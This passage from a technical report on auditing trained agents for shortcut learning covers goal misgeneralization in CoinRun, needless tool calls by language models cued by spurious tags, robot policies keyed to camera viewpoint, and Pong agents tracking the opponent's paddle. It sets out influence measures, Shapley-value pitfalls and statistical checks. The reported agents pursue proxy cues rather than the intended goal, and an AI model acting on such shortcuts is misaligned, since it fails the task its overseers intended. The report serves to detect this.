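| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut was clear at an agreement rate of 80% and had largely vanished at 70%. On GSM8K, the effect hardly changed between 100% and 80%, so the decline looks more abrupt than steady. If half the training questions carried the cue at every level, an agreement rate of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.60, and 70% corresponds to 0.40, which is also the correlation in the invented upper middle band.

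Each row comes from a single training run of 30 steps. The 50% run gives a rough idea of the noise, because the cue was uninformative there but still raised searches on DeepMath by 2.1 points. The drop from 11.7 to 0.0 is much larger. But whether a shortcut forms at all may vary between runs, so without repeated runs it is hard to tell whether the change really occurs between 80% and 70%. The researchers leave open whether other cues or longer training would produce the same threshold.

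Yang and colleagues' other experiments show that even a perfect correlation may have little effect. They put tags associated with programming on every maths question in training and tested whether the tags led the model to run Python on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the factual collection also used in training, the largest increase in Python use was 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 for the same tag in a model that had never trained with it. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between about 45% and 50%. They attribute the small effect to this difference in competence, arguing that the model had learned to use search, but not Python, well enough for a cue to become attached to it.

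The meaning of the cue also mattered. Putting the programming tags on the factual questions instead raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model had learned to search. A "REFERENCE" tag raised searches on GSM8K by 20.1 points. The evidence on competence is weaker because it comes from comparing one tool that the model learned to use with one that it did not. But it suggests that a region with a strong correlation might show no influence because the agent never learned the task there.

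The researchers also removed the shortcut without changing the correlation. The original reward did not penalise unnecessary searches as long as the final answer was right. The new reward deducted 0.5 for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. The cue still appeared on every factual question and no maths question, but its effect on searches fell to 0.3 points or less.

### The CoinRun experiments

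An older set of experiments gave a different result for how much disagreement is enough. In a 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on the game CoinRun ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, the only source of reward. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the training levels. They also trained a series of agents with the coin at a random position in a varying share of levels, and tested all of them on levels with randomly placed coins.

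Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed it and ran to the end. More random levels reduced this further. With 2% random placement, the coin was still at the end of at least 98% of training levels, well above the rate at which the tool-using models lost their shortcut. Enlarging the area in which a maze goal could appear produced a similar gradual improvement.

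The difference may come from the number of counterexamples. The CoinRun agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is 2,000 levels. The language models trained on 1,000 questions. If 500 of them carried the cue, an agreement rate of 80% left only 100 counterexamples. Mistakes also had different consequences, since an agent that misses the coin gets no reward, while a model that searches needlessly can still answer correctly. Both explanations fit the results, and if either is right, the agreement rate only partly indicates how strongly training discourages a shortcut.

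CoinRun agents didn't ignore the coin completely, even when they were trained with it always at the end of the level, a perfect correlation. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident, and used this as a baseline for ignoring the coin completely. The trained agents missed the coin less often than that baseline implies.

Several cues can also have the same correlation with reward. In CoinRun, the coin was always to the agent's right and next to the end wall. The network's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to states near the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. An auditor who calculates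 the correlation for one cue should therefore look for others that always accompany it.

### Correlation between parts of a dataset

Sometimes there is no correlation within any region but a strong one in the combined data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found this problem in robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward. Their main example is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes recorded by different laboratories, each using its own cameras, rooms and tasks. When the researchers asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

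They model such a collection as two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or camera viewpoints in common. Within each sub-dataset, task and viewpoint are independent. They measure the correlation between task u and viewpoint v in the combined data by normalised mutual information,

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 4 / (C + 4),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and C is the sum of the task and viewpoint entropies within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. The ordinary mutual information is one bit in both cases, because the viewpoint always reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from. Greater variety only makes that bit a smaller part of the total uncertainty.

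If an auditor used these two sub-datasets as regions, the correlation would be zero or undefined in each, and the map would not show the only correlation in the data. The auditor can detect this by comparing the pooled correlation with the regional ones. In the lamp maze, the bands' correlations, weighted by their shares of episodes, average 0.44. The pooled correlation is also 0.44, so none of it comes from differences between bands.

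In simulation, Xing and colleagues built training sets from two halves, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, then tested the policies on viewpoints from one half combined with object positions from the other. Widening each half's range of viewpoints, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made the policies rely less on viewpoint. Mutual information can't explain all of this, since it is the same for any two ranges that don't overlap, however far apart. The researchers suggest that networks learn first from the features that vary most, so they rely more on viewpoint when it differs more obviously between the halves. But increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a separate viewpoint for every task, reduced one model's success in these tests to zero.

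They also fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot policy, on a real robot arm. The training data showed one object only from viewpoint A and another only from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints in testing, the policy scored 0.6 on their scale of shortcut behaviour and succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, the shortcut score fell to zero and the success rate rose to 75%.

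The new demonstrations didn't show either of the original objects from a different viewpoint. If all three objects had equal numbers of demonstrations, the mutual information between object and viewpoint fell only from 1 bit to 0.67. Experience with the third object seems to have changed how the policy handled the original two. Similarly, training in the lower bands of the lamp maze, where the lamp is useless, might weaken the agent's reliance on it in the top band. An estimate of the lamp's influence there based only on the top band's training correlations would then be too high.

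### What the order of training adds

The experiments so far each had a single training stage. Brown and Young trained their maze agents to seek one coloured shape, or two in successive stages. Each stage lasted three million steps. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage and 96 with two. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 episodes per pair with both objects in the maze and recording which one the agent reached first. They then gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

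After the second stage, agents still valued features of the first goal, even those the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version that treats all features as equally easy to learn, a training stage changes the list of feature values w to

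w′ = w + [(c − φ·w) / (φ·φ)] φ,

where φ marks the features of the current goal and c is the value at which learning stops. Take an invented case with c = 1 and all values initially zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.5 in equal parts, so red rises to 0.75 and ring to only 0.25. In the second stage, both features accompanied the reward every time, yet the agent values red three times as much. It also values a red cross at 1.25 and a red ring, its most recent goal, at 1.

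The order of the stages had a fairly small effect overall. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, while a version that used only the last stage did worse. An auditor therefore needs data from earlier stages as well as the latest one, though their exact order matters less. Each agent came from a single run and all had the same type of network, so the size of these effects could differ with other runs or networks. Policy confounding is a reason not to rely on early data alone, since the PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze got worse on the ice late in training.

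### What a threshold would mean for the map

If the threshold of about 80% applied to the lamp maze, the agent would rely on the lamp in the top band, where the spurious relationship holds in 95% of episodes, but not in the upper middle band, where it holds in 70%. If influence were instead proportional to correlation, the lamp's influence in the upper middle band would be 44% of its influence in the top band, because the correlations are 0.40 and 0.90. Finding no influence in the upper middle band would therefore be evidence against proportionality, but not against a shortcut. It is best to decide which pattern to expect before measuring, because many different maps will seem to match the training correlations if the auditor accepts either pattern afterwards.

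It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to the overall agreement rate or to the rate in each region. Yang and colleagues varied one rate for the whole training set, so their results don't show whether a network can learn a separate rule for each region. An agent that learned a single rule for the lamp might respond to the overall rate of 72% and show no shortcut anywhere. If it learned to follow the lamp, it might do so even in the bottom band, where the lamp was useless.

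A threshold also makes the choice of regions more important. Suppose the cue agrees with the right action 95% of the time in half of a region and 55% in the other half. The region's average is 75%, which would suggest no shortcut, although half of the region is well above the threshold. If influence were proportional to correlation, the average correlation would still correctly predict the region's average influence. Smaller regions would separate the two halves, but their agreement rates would be less certain. With 50 logged states and an observed rate of 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, too large to distinguish 80% reliably from 70%.

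## Measuring how much the feature influences behaviour

The training correlations would be the same even if the agent ignored the lamp. A feature swap can show whether the agent ignores the lamp, and it requires only the trained policy and a way to edit its observations.

### The feature swap

For a region R, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw n states from R, preferably from many newly generated mazes.
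2. Copy each state s and change only the spurious feature in the copy, which becomes s′. In the lamp maze, this means moving the lamp to the other side of the junction.
3. Check that s′ is a possible state, that it still belongs to R and that the right action is the same as in s. Discard the pair if any of these conditions fails.
4. Run the policy on s and s′ and record the probability of every action.
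5. Calculate the distance D between the two sets of probabilities and average it over all the pairs.

In symbols, the feature's influence in R is

I(R) = (1/n) Σᵢ D(π(· | sᵢ), π(· | sᵢ′)).

The two states in a pair differ only in the edit, so the edit must cause any difference in the probabilities. With images, however, an auditor can easily change more than they intended. Many game agents receive the last four frames together. If the auditor moves an object only in the newest frame, the object appears to jump, and the agent may respond to the jump. If the agent has a memory, it may still hold the object's old position, so the auditor has to edit the whole sequence of observations that led to the state.

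Some robot policies turn random noise into a movement instead of outputting probabilities. *PERTURBOT* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) used the same noise for the edited and unedited inputs, so that random variation would not count as a response to the edit.

Swapping something that was never related to the right action also gives a useful baseline. If moving a potted plant at the junction changes the probabilities by 0.03 on average, a change of 0.04 from moving the lamp needs no special explanation.

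### Probability and log-odds

A common choice for D is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. The factor of ½ corrects for counting each shift in probability twice, once for the action that gains it and once for the action that loses it. If an agent chooses up, left and right with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the swap and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after it, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. With only two actions, the distance is the size of the change in either action's probability.

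The table gives the invented agent's results. For simplicity, all states in a band have the same probabilities, and left and right are symmetrical.

| Band (invented) | Probability of going to the goal, lamp on the goal's side | Probability of going to the goal, lamp opposite | Influence (total variation) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 4.38 |
| Upper middle | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.85 |
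| Lower middle | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Bottom | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

In the top band, the agent goes to the lamp's side 62% of the time when the lamp and the goal are on opposite sides. The average influence over all bands is 0.29 if the auditor weights each band by its share of training episodes, and 0.22 if the auditor weights all four equally.

Recording only the agent's most probable action would lose much of this information. That action changes only in the top band, so the lamp would appear to have no influence in the upper middle band. Total variation doesn't show the direction of a change. If the lamp attracted the agent in half the states of a band and repelled it in the other half, by 0.30 each time, the influence would be 0.30 even though the average pull towards the lamp was zero. The signed difference d from the discussion of regression trees does show the direction,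 and a dependence learned from the top band's correlation should make d positive.

The last column of the table uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which give more weight to changes near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is 2.31 in log-odds, since the agent makes ten times as many mistakes. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is only 0.41 in log-odds, although it is the larger change in probability (0.10 compared with 0.009).

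A regional map of total variation can be misleading because an agent may be more confident in some regions than in others. Suppose that moving the lamp to the wrong side lowered the log-odds of going to the goal by 2 in every state. The probability of going to the goal would fall from 0.98 to 0.87 in one state and from 0.88 to 0.50 in another, so the total variation would be 0.11 in the first and 0.38 in the second. The map would show a hot spot where the agent was least confident, even though the lamp had the same effect on the log-odds everywhere.

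Log-odds can mislead in the other direction. If the probability of an action rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the log-odds change by 6.9, more than in any band of the invented maze, but nobody would notice a difference in behaviour. Total variation is therefore a reasonable main measure, with log-odds as a check. For the invented agent, the bands rank in the same order on both measures. The agent was also already most confident in the top band, so low confidence can't explain the peak there.

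### Edits that create unfamiliar states

In the top band, the agent occasionally saw states with the lamp opposite the goal during training. If the lamp had always been on the goal's side, every swapped copy of a training state would be new to the agent. A network may respond erratically to unfamiliar images, so the measured influence could include these erratic responses as well as any reliance on the lamp. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this an out-of-distribution problem, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list it among the common failures of methods that assign importance to features.

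The direction of the change helps to distinguish confusion from reliance on the lamp. A confused agent should choose more evenly between two actions, while an agent that follows the lamp will often choose the wrong side more than half the time. The fall to 0.38 in the top band is therefore hard to explain by confusion alone, but the fall to 0.75 in the upper middle band fits either explanation.

If the correlation was imperfect during training, the auditor can also check the result using the training log. A log of 100,000 episodes of the lamp maze contains about 2,000 from the top band with the lamp opposite the goal. The auditor can run the finished policy on those states unedited. If it goes to the goal about 38% of the time there too, the edit itself did not cause the result.

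The kind of edit also matters. Moving the lamp leaves one goal and one lamp in the picture, as in training. Deleting it leaves no lamp, and covering it with a grey square adds an object the agent has never seen. Deletion may still be useful because it shows how the agent performs without the cue, but poor performance is harder to interpret.

### From one decision to a whole episode

The invented agent makes a single choice, so a change in its action probabilities is also a change in its success rate. In a longer task, the two changes can differ widely in size. Suppose an agent must make ten correct moves in a row, and a cue lowers the probability of making each one correctly from 0.99 to 0.97. The influence at each step is 0.02, but the probability of making all ten correctly falls from 0.90 to 0.74.

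A feature can strongly influence a decision without affecting the result. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the left and right turns both lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign determines which way the car turns without changing how far it drives.

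An auditor can measure the effect on results directly by running whole episodes with the feature in each position. But after the first action that differs, the two runs pass through different states. One run may fail in a region that the other never enters, so the auditor can't attribute the difference in success to either region. The auditor can partly fix this by changing the feature only while the agent is in the region of interest and restoring it when the agent leaves. Any later difference in success must then have started in that region.

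Another design keeps the agent's route fixed. The auditor records one run, makes several versions of every frame, and passes each version through the network without acting on the output. Researchers have tried this with an agent that collects coloured keys and a gem, by replacing the object at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze. They compared activity inside the network rather than action probabilities. The same parts of the network responded to all four objects, but at different levels. The network therefore distinguished the objects, but this doesn't show that the differences affected the agent's movements, and the way to the end of the arm was the same for every object.

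### Influence from the intended feature

A policy that always turns left has a lamp influence of zero in every band, but it reaches the goal only half the time. Low influence from the spurious feature is therefore a good sign only if the agent still responds to the intended feature. The auditor can check this by moving the goal and leaving the lamp where it is.

Suppose the lamp and the goal are both on the left in the top band, and the invented agent goes left with probability 0.98. If the auditor moves only the goal to the right, the agent goes right with probability 0.38 and left with probability 0.62, so the goal's influence is 0.98 − 0.62 = 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.70, 0.76 and 0.73 in the other bands. The lamp's influence in the top band is 0.60, but the auditor also needs the goal's figure to see that the lamp has more influence there.

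Liu and colleagues built this requirement into a score for robot policies. Their policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and learned from demonstrations rather than from reward. The researchers edited each of 100 observations in two ways. A null edit, such as adding an object out of the robot's way, should leave the action unchanged. A causal edit, such as naming a different object in the instruction, should change the action by a known amount Δa*. If o is the original observation, e(o) the edited one and a* the correct action for o, the two measures are

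R = average of ‖π(e(o)) − π(o)‖ / ‖a*‖ over null edits,

S = average of ⟨π(e(o)) − π(o), Δa*⟩ / ‖Δa*‖² over causal edits.

R is the unwanted response, relative to the size of the correct action. S is the fraction of the required change that the policy actually makes. After limiting both to values between 0 and 1, the researchers combine them into

GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / [S + (1 − R)],

which is high only if the policy is both stable under null edits (a high 1 − R) and responsive to causal ones (a high S).

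One of their comparisons shows why both parts are necessary. In tests with a distracting object near the robot's wrist camera, an ordinary policy reached for the distractor in 68% of trials, compared with 12% for a policy without the wrist camera. But when the instruction asked for that object, the policy without the camera selected it in 48% of trials, compared with 88% for the ordinary policy. It also succeeded less often in the main task, at 26% compared with 42%. A score for stability alone ranked the policy without the camera above the ordinary one, but on visual edits GroundFscore ranked it below, at 0.16 compared with 0.28.

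The study also gives some evidence on whether single-step comparisons predict behaviour over whole episodes. Liu and colleagues calculated the scores for 36 trained policies (12 training conditions, three runs each) and compared them with the policies' failures in robot trials designed to expose shortcuts.

| Measure | Rank correlation with avoiding failures |
|---|---|
| GroundFscore | 0.72 |
| Stability alone | 0.44 |
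| Responsiveness alone | 0.38 |
| Success in the ordinary task | 0.31 |

The combined score predicted failures best and needed no robot trials. Its advantage over task success was 0.41, though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.12 to 0.68. The 12 conditions also had very different training data, so the score might be worse at separating more similar policies.

### Importance maps and Pong

An importance map, or saliency map, colours an image by how much each part contributes to the network's output. An auditor can make one for any state without editing objects, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if the relevant pixels changed.

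In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent follows the ball's height with a slight delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a correlation of more than 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. Importance maps for their trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong. The researchers then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, and the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

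The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, but a viewer couldn't tell from them whether the agent used the paddle to plan its shots, which would be reasonable, or as a substitute for the ball.

These agents had never seen a screen with only one paddle, so unfamiliarity might account for part of the collapse when the opponent was hidden. Other evidence makes it more likely that they relied on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents whose policies they could read as decision trees. One tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Agents trained without information about the opponent could play whether it was visible or hidden. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but stops moving while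 the ball travels towards the agent.

Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, had already found signs of the shortcut in their own version of Pong when Delfosse and colleagues called it previously unknown. After training against an opponent that always tracked the ball, their agents often won with the full 21 points. Against a human, or an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached, the same agents did no better than random play. A missing paddle can't explain this failure, because both paddles were in the game throughout, but a new opponent also returns the ball differently, which puts the agent in new situations. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the opponent's paddle served as a second indicator of the ball's position. An agent they then trained with a larger ball could compete with a human.

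A similar mistake can occur in the tools researchers use to study a game. Dillies and colleagues developed a program that infers a game's rules from recorded play. In Pong, it equated the opponent's vertical speed with the ball's because that simple rule fitted nearly every frame. The researchers suggest the program could correct itself by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the opponent's movement changes directly as a result.

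The Pong experiments measured scores over whole games, so they don't show in which states the agents relied on the opponent's paddle. An auditor could find out with a feature swap, by moving the paddle in individual frames and averaging the agent's response separately for different ball positions. But the paddle's position and the ball's have a correlation above 99%, so nearly all of the edited frames would be unfamiliar to the agent.

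Importance maps from different methods can also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method makes assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting those assumptions.

### Shapley values for agents

If an observation has many features, their effects may depend on one another. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit for an output among all the features. For a set F of n features, feature i receives

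φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum covers every subset C of the other features. Here v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known, so the second bracket is the difference that learning feature i makes. The first bracket weights these differences so that φᵢ is the average over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. The credits always add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none.

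Beechey and colleagues apply this to agents in a framework called SVERL, which extends their 2023 paper. It distinguishes three things that one might want to explain:

- Behaviour is the probability of an action in a given state.
- An outcome is the return that the agent can expect from that state. To calculate v(C), the agent acts on the features in C alone in that state, but uses all features everywhere else.
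- A prediction is an estimate of the return, made by the agent or by an observer.

The road sign at the first junction affects the car's behaviour but not the outcome. The distance on the sign may affect an observer's prediction even if the car never uses it. This report defines the lamp's influence as its effect on behaviour, rather than on outcomes or predictions.

A policy needs a complete observation, so there has to be a rule for what v(C) means when some features are unknown. For behaviour, SVERL averages the policy over the states that the agent visits and that share the known features:

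v(C) = Σ_s′ p^π(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′),

where s_C is the set of known feature values and p^π is how often the agent is in each state when it follows its own policy. Among all rules that use only the known features, this one is the closest to the original policy in mean squared error.

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical because there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each needs an average over the state space. Twenty features give more than a million subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a faster method, FastSVERL. It trains one network to estimate v(C) for any state and subset, and another to estimate the Shapley values, so the training is shared across all states. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained to its optimum, would recover the exact values in every state the agent visits. By comparison, swapping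 one feature needs only two runs of the policy per state.

### Credit for a lamp that the agent ignores

The rule for unknown features can create a shortcut that doesn't exist. Take a second invented policy that ignores the lamp and always goes to the goal, and consider a state with both on the left. The output is the probability of going left. Suppose the auditor fills in unknown features from their conditional distribution within the band, so that they match the known ones as often as they did in training. If p is the band's agreement rate, then

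- v(nothing known) = 0.5, because the goal is equally often on each side,
- v(goal known) = 1,
- v(lamp known) = p, because that is how often the goal is on the left when the lamp is,
- v(both known) = 1.

The lamp's Shapley value is the average of what it adds first and what it adds second:

φ(lamp) = ½[(p − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = (p − 0.5)/2.

This gives 0.225 in the top band, 0.10 in the upper middle band and 0 in the other two. The formula equals (2p − 1)/4, which is a quarter of the band's training correlation. An auditor who compared the maps of correlation and influence would find that they match perfectly, even though the agent has no shortcut.

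The alternative is to fill in unknown features by intervention. The auditor fixes the lamp on the left and draws the goal's side from its overall distribution, regardless of the lamp. Then v(lamp known) is 0.5, and the lamp receives no credit in any band. The table compares both methods for this policy and for the original invented agent, whose choices do depend on the lamp.

| Band (invented) | Policy that ignores the lamp: conditional | Policy that ignores the lamp: intervention | Original agent: conditional | Original agent: intervention |
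|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.225 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.300 |
| Upper middle | 0.100 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Lower middle | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

In the top band, the conditional method barely distinguishes a policy that ignores the lamp from one that shifts by 60 percentage points when the lamp is moved, while the intervention method separates them clearly. In this maze, the intervention method's values for the original agent are exactly half of those from the feature swap, so it adds no information to the swap when there is only one cue to study.

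Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an extreme version of the same example. Two binary features always match, and the function uses only the first. When both are 1, the conditional method credits the unused feature with 0.25. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) extends the example to features that match with probability p, as the goal and the lamp do.

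Shapley values guarantee zero credit to a feature that never changes v, but a feature that the policy ignores can still change v. Under conditional filling, the lamp's side changes v because it provides information about the goal. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that unused features can receive credit in this way. They mainly use conditional filling, although their framework also permits the other kind. FastSVERL estimates the same conditional averages, so a more accurate approximation would still include the false credit. The averages also depend on which states the agent visits, so correlations created by its own behaviour can add to the credit.

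Conditional filling does have uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the question. In one of their examples, a model predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The conditional method still gives credit to body mass index, which correlates with the features the model uses. This can help reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute. In another test, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional method recovered more of those genes from a fitted model, because it spread credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only some of them.

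The result was the opposite for loan applicants. Chen and colleagues ranked the features behind each applicant's predicted risk of default and changed them to average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the intervention ranking, because the conditional ranking included features that the model hardly used. Like these applicants, an auditor who wants to know whether the lamp affects an agent's choices needs the intervention method. It has the same drawback as the feature swap. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that intervening on features produces samples that don't represent the original data.

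The name of a software package may not reveal which method it uses. Janzing and colleagues note that the theory behind SHAP, a widely used package, was based on conditional averages, but its code approximated them with unconditional ones. They consider the unconditional averages correct, and worried that others would "improve" the package by making it follow the theory more closely. An auditor can test any measure of influence by applying it to a hand-written policy that goes to the goal and never uses the lamp. The result should be zero in every band, including the one with the strongest training correlation.

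## What counts as concentration in a region

The lamp's influence on the invented agent is 0.60 in the top band, 0.20 in the upper middle band, 0.04 in the lower middle band and 0.03 in the bottom band. An auditor can summarise these four values in several ways.

| Summary (invented agent) | Calculation | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by training visits | 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.03) | 0.294 | The lamp's average effect in the episodes used for training |
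| Unweighted mean | 0.87 / 4 | 0.2175 | Its average effect if all four bands were equally common |
| Top band's share of the summed influence | 0.60 / 0.87 | 69% | How unevenly the influence is spread over the bands |
| Slope of influence on training correlation | Least-squares line through four points | 0.62 | How much more influence the lamp has where it was a better guide in training |

The top band's share measures concentration because it can be compared with the 25% each band would have under an even spread. Neither mean does, since very different maps can have the same average. But the share does not reflect the size of the influence. If all four values were a hundred times smaller, it would still be 69%, although the lamp would hardly affect the agent. The share also depends on where the boundaries lie. Merging the two lower bands would raise it to 72% and the even share to 33%, so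 it is best to report the share together with the regional values.

Only the slope uses the training correlations, which are 0.90, 0.40, 0 and 0. It implies the lamp's influence would be about 0.62 higher in a band where the lamp was a perfect guide than in one where it was useless. The top band largely determines this figure, and without that band the slope falls to 0.41.

These summaries also need a measure of uncertainty, because influence counts as concentrated only if the difference between bands is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the auditor had estimated each band's influence from 100 pairs of states, with a standard error of 0.04. The gap of 0.40 between the top two bands would be about seven times its standard error, while chance could easily produce the gap of 0.01 between the bottom two. The slope would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.72. This agent's influence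 is clearly concentrated in the top band, but it's much less clear that the concentration is related to the training correlation.

### Why four regions are weak evidence

A permutation test measures how often a match this good would arise by chance. The four training correlations can be assigned to the four bands in 4! = 24 ways, but two of the correlations are zero, so only 12 of the assignments are distinct. The actual assignment gives the largest slope of the 12, because it pairs the highest correlation with the highest influence and the second highest with the second highest. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a slope at least this large under random assignment, is therefore 1/12, or 8.3%.

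No result could have been better. Even a perfect match between the two maps would miss the usual 5% threshold.

Drawing more random arrangements doesn't help. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the p-value as (b + 1)/(m + 1) when the test goes through every arrangement, where m is the number of arrangements other than the actual one and b is the number of those that do better. The added 1 stands for the actual arrangement. In the lamp maze, m is 11 and b is 0, so the p-value is 1/12.

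More regions would help if their correlations differed. A fifth band with a correlation of its own would give 60 arrangements and a lowest possible p-value of 1.7%. Cutting each existing band in half would give 420 arrangements but not much more evidence, because the two halves of a band have the same training correlation and probably similar influence.

The test also assumes that every arrangement is equally likely if there is no connection, which is doubtful for neighbouring bands. The training correlation falls or stays level from each band to the next, going from the top of the maze to the bottom. If the influence rose or fell steadily down the maze for some unrelated reason, one of those two directions would match, so the chance of a match would be nearer one half than one twelfth.

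### States, levels and training seeds

The bootstrap is the usual way to put an interval around a summary. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the summary, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The meaning of the interval depends on what kind of item the auditor resamples.

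Resampling the states in a fixed set of mazes shows how precisely the auditor has measured one agent in those mazes. Resampling whole mazes shows how much the result would vary across other mazes from the same generator. Neither shows how the result might change if the designers trained the agent again. To estimate that, the auditor has to train several agents with different seeds and resample the seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and changing it usually changes the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on.

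Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a single rat and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat. We learn little about the subspecies from one rat's run through a maze, because rats differ in their genes and upbringing, just as agents differ in their initial weights and the experience they happen to collect. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make the same distinction for BERT, a widely used language model. Most published findings about BERT came from a few released copies, so it was unclear whether they applied to the training procedure or only to those copies. The team trained 25 new copies so that researchers could check.

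An invented calculation shows why testing one agent more thoroughly is no substitute. Suppose a band's influence has a standard deviation of 0.2 between agents and 0.4 between pairs of states for the same agent. If the auditor tests n agents on k independent pairs each, the standard error for the training method is

√(0.2²/n + 0.4²/(nk)).

Testing one agent on 400 pairs gives a standard error of 0.201, and using 40,000 pairs would only reduce it to 0.200. Testing ten agents on 40 pairs each also uses 400 pairs, but the standard error is 0.066.

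Treating the 400 pairs from one agent as 400 independent tests of the training method is pseudoreplication. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, what the researcher measures. Here the treatment is training, so the experimental unit is the agent. The mistake is common in biology. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies that treated parents and measured their offspring. Researchers counted the wrong unit in 46% of the studies and clearly counted the right one in only 22%.

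The resampling should also match the design of the test. If every agent faces the same mazes, the auditor can resample agents and mazes separately, as Sellam and colleagues do with seeds and test examples. If each agent has its own mazes, the auditor should resample the agents first and then each agent's mazes. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* (Kulkarni, Wang and Bertozzi, 2022) provides software for nested data that combines this kind of resampling with a permutation test.

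Additional seeds don't make up for having too few regions. If ten agents all have their highest influence in the top band, this is good evidence that the training method produces the pattern. But in all ten runs the top band had the strongest correlation and also differed from the other bands in the same other ways, so the runs can't separate the effect of the correlation from the effects of those differences.

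### Colour, shape and the random seed

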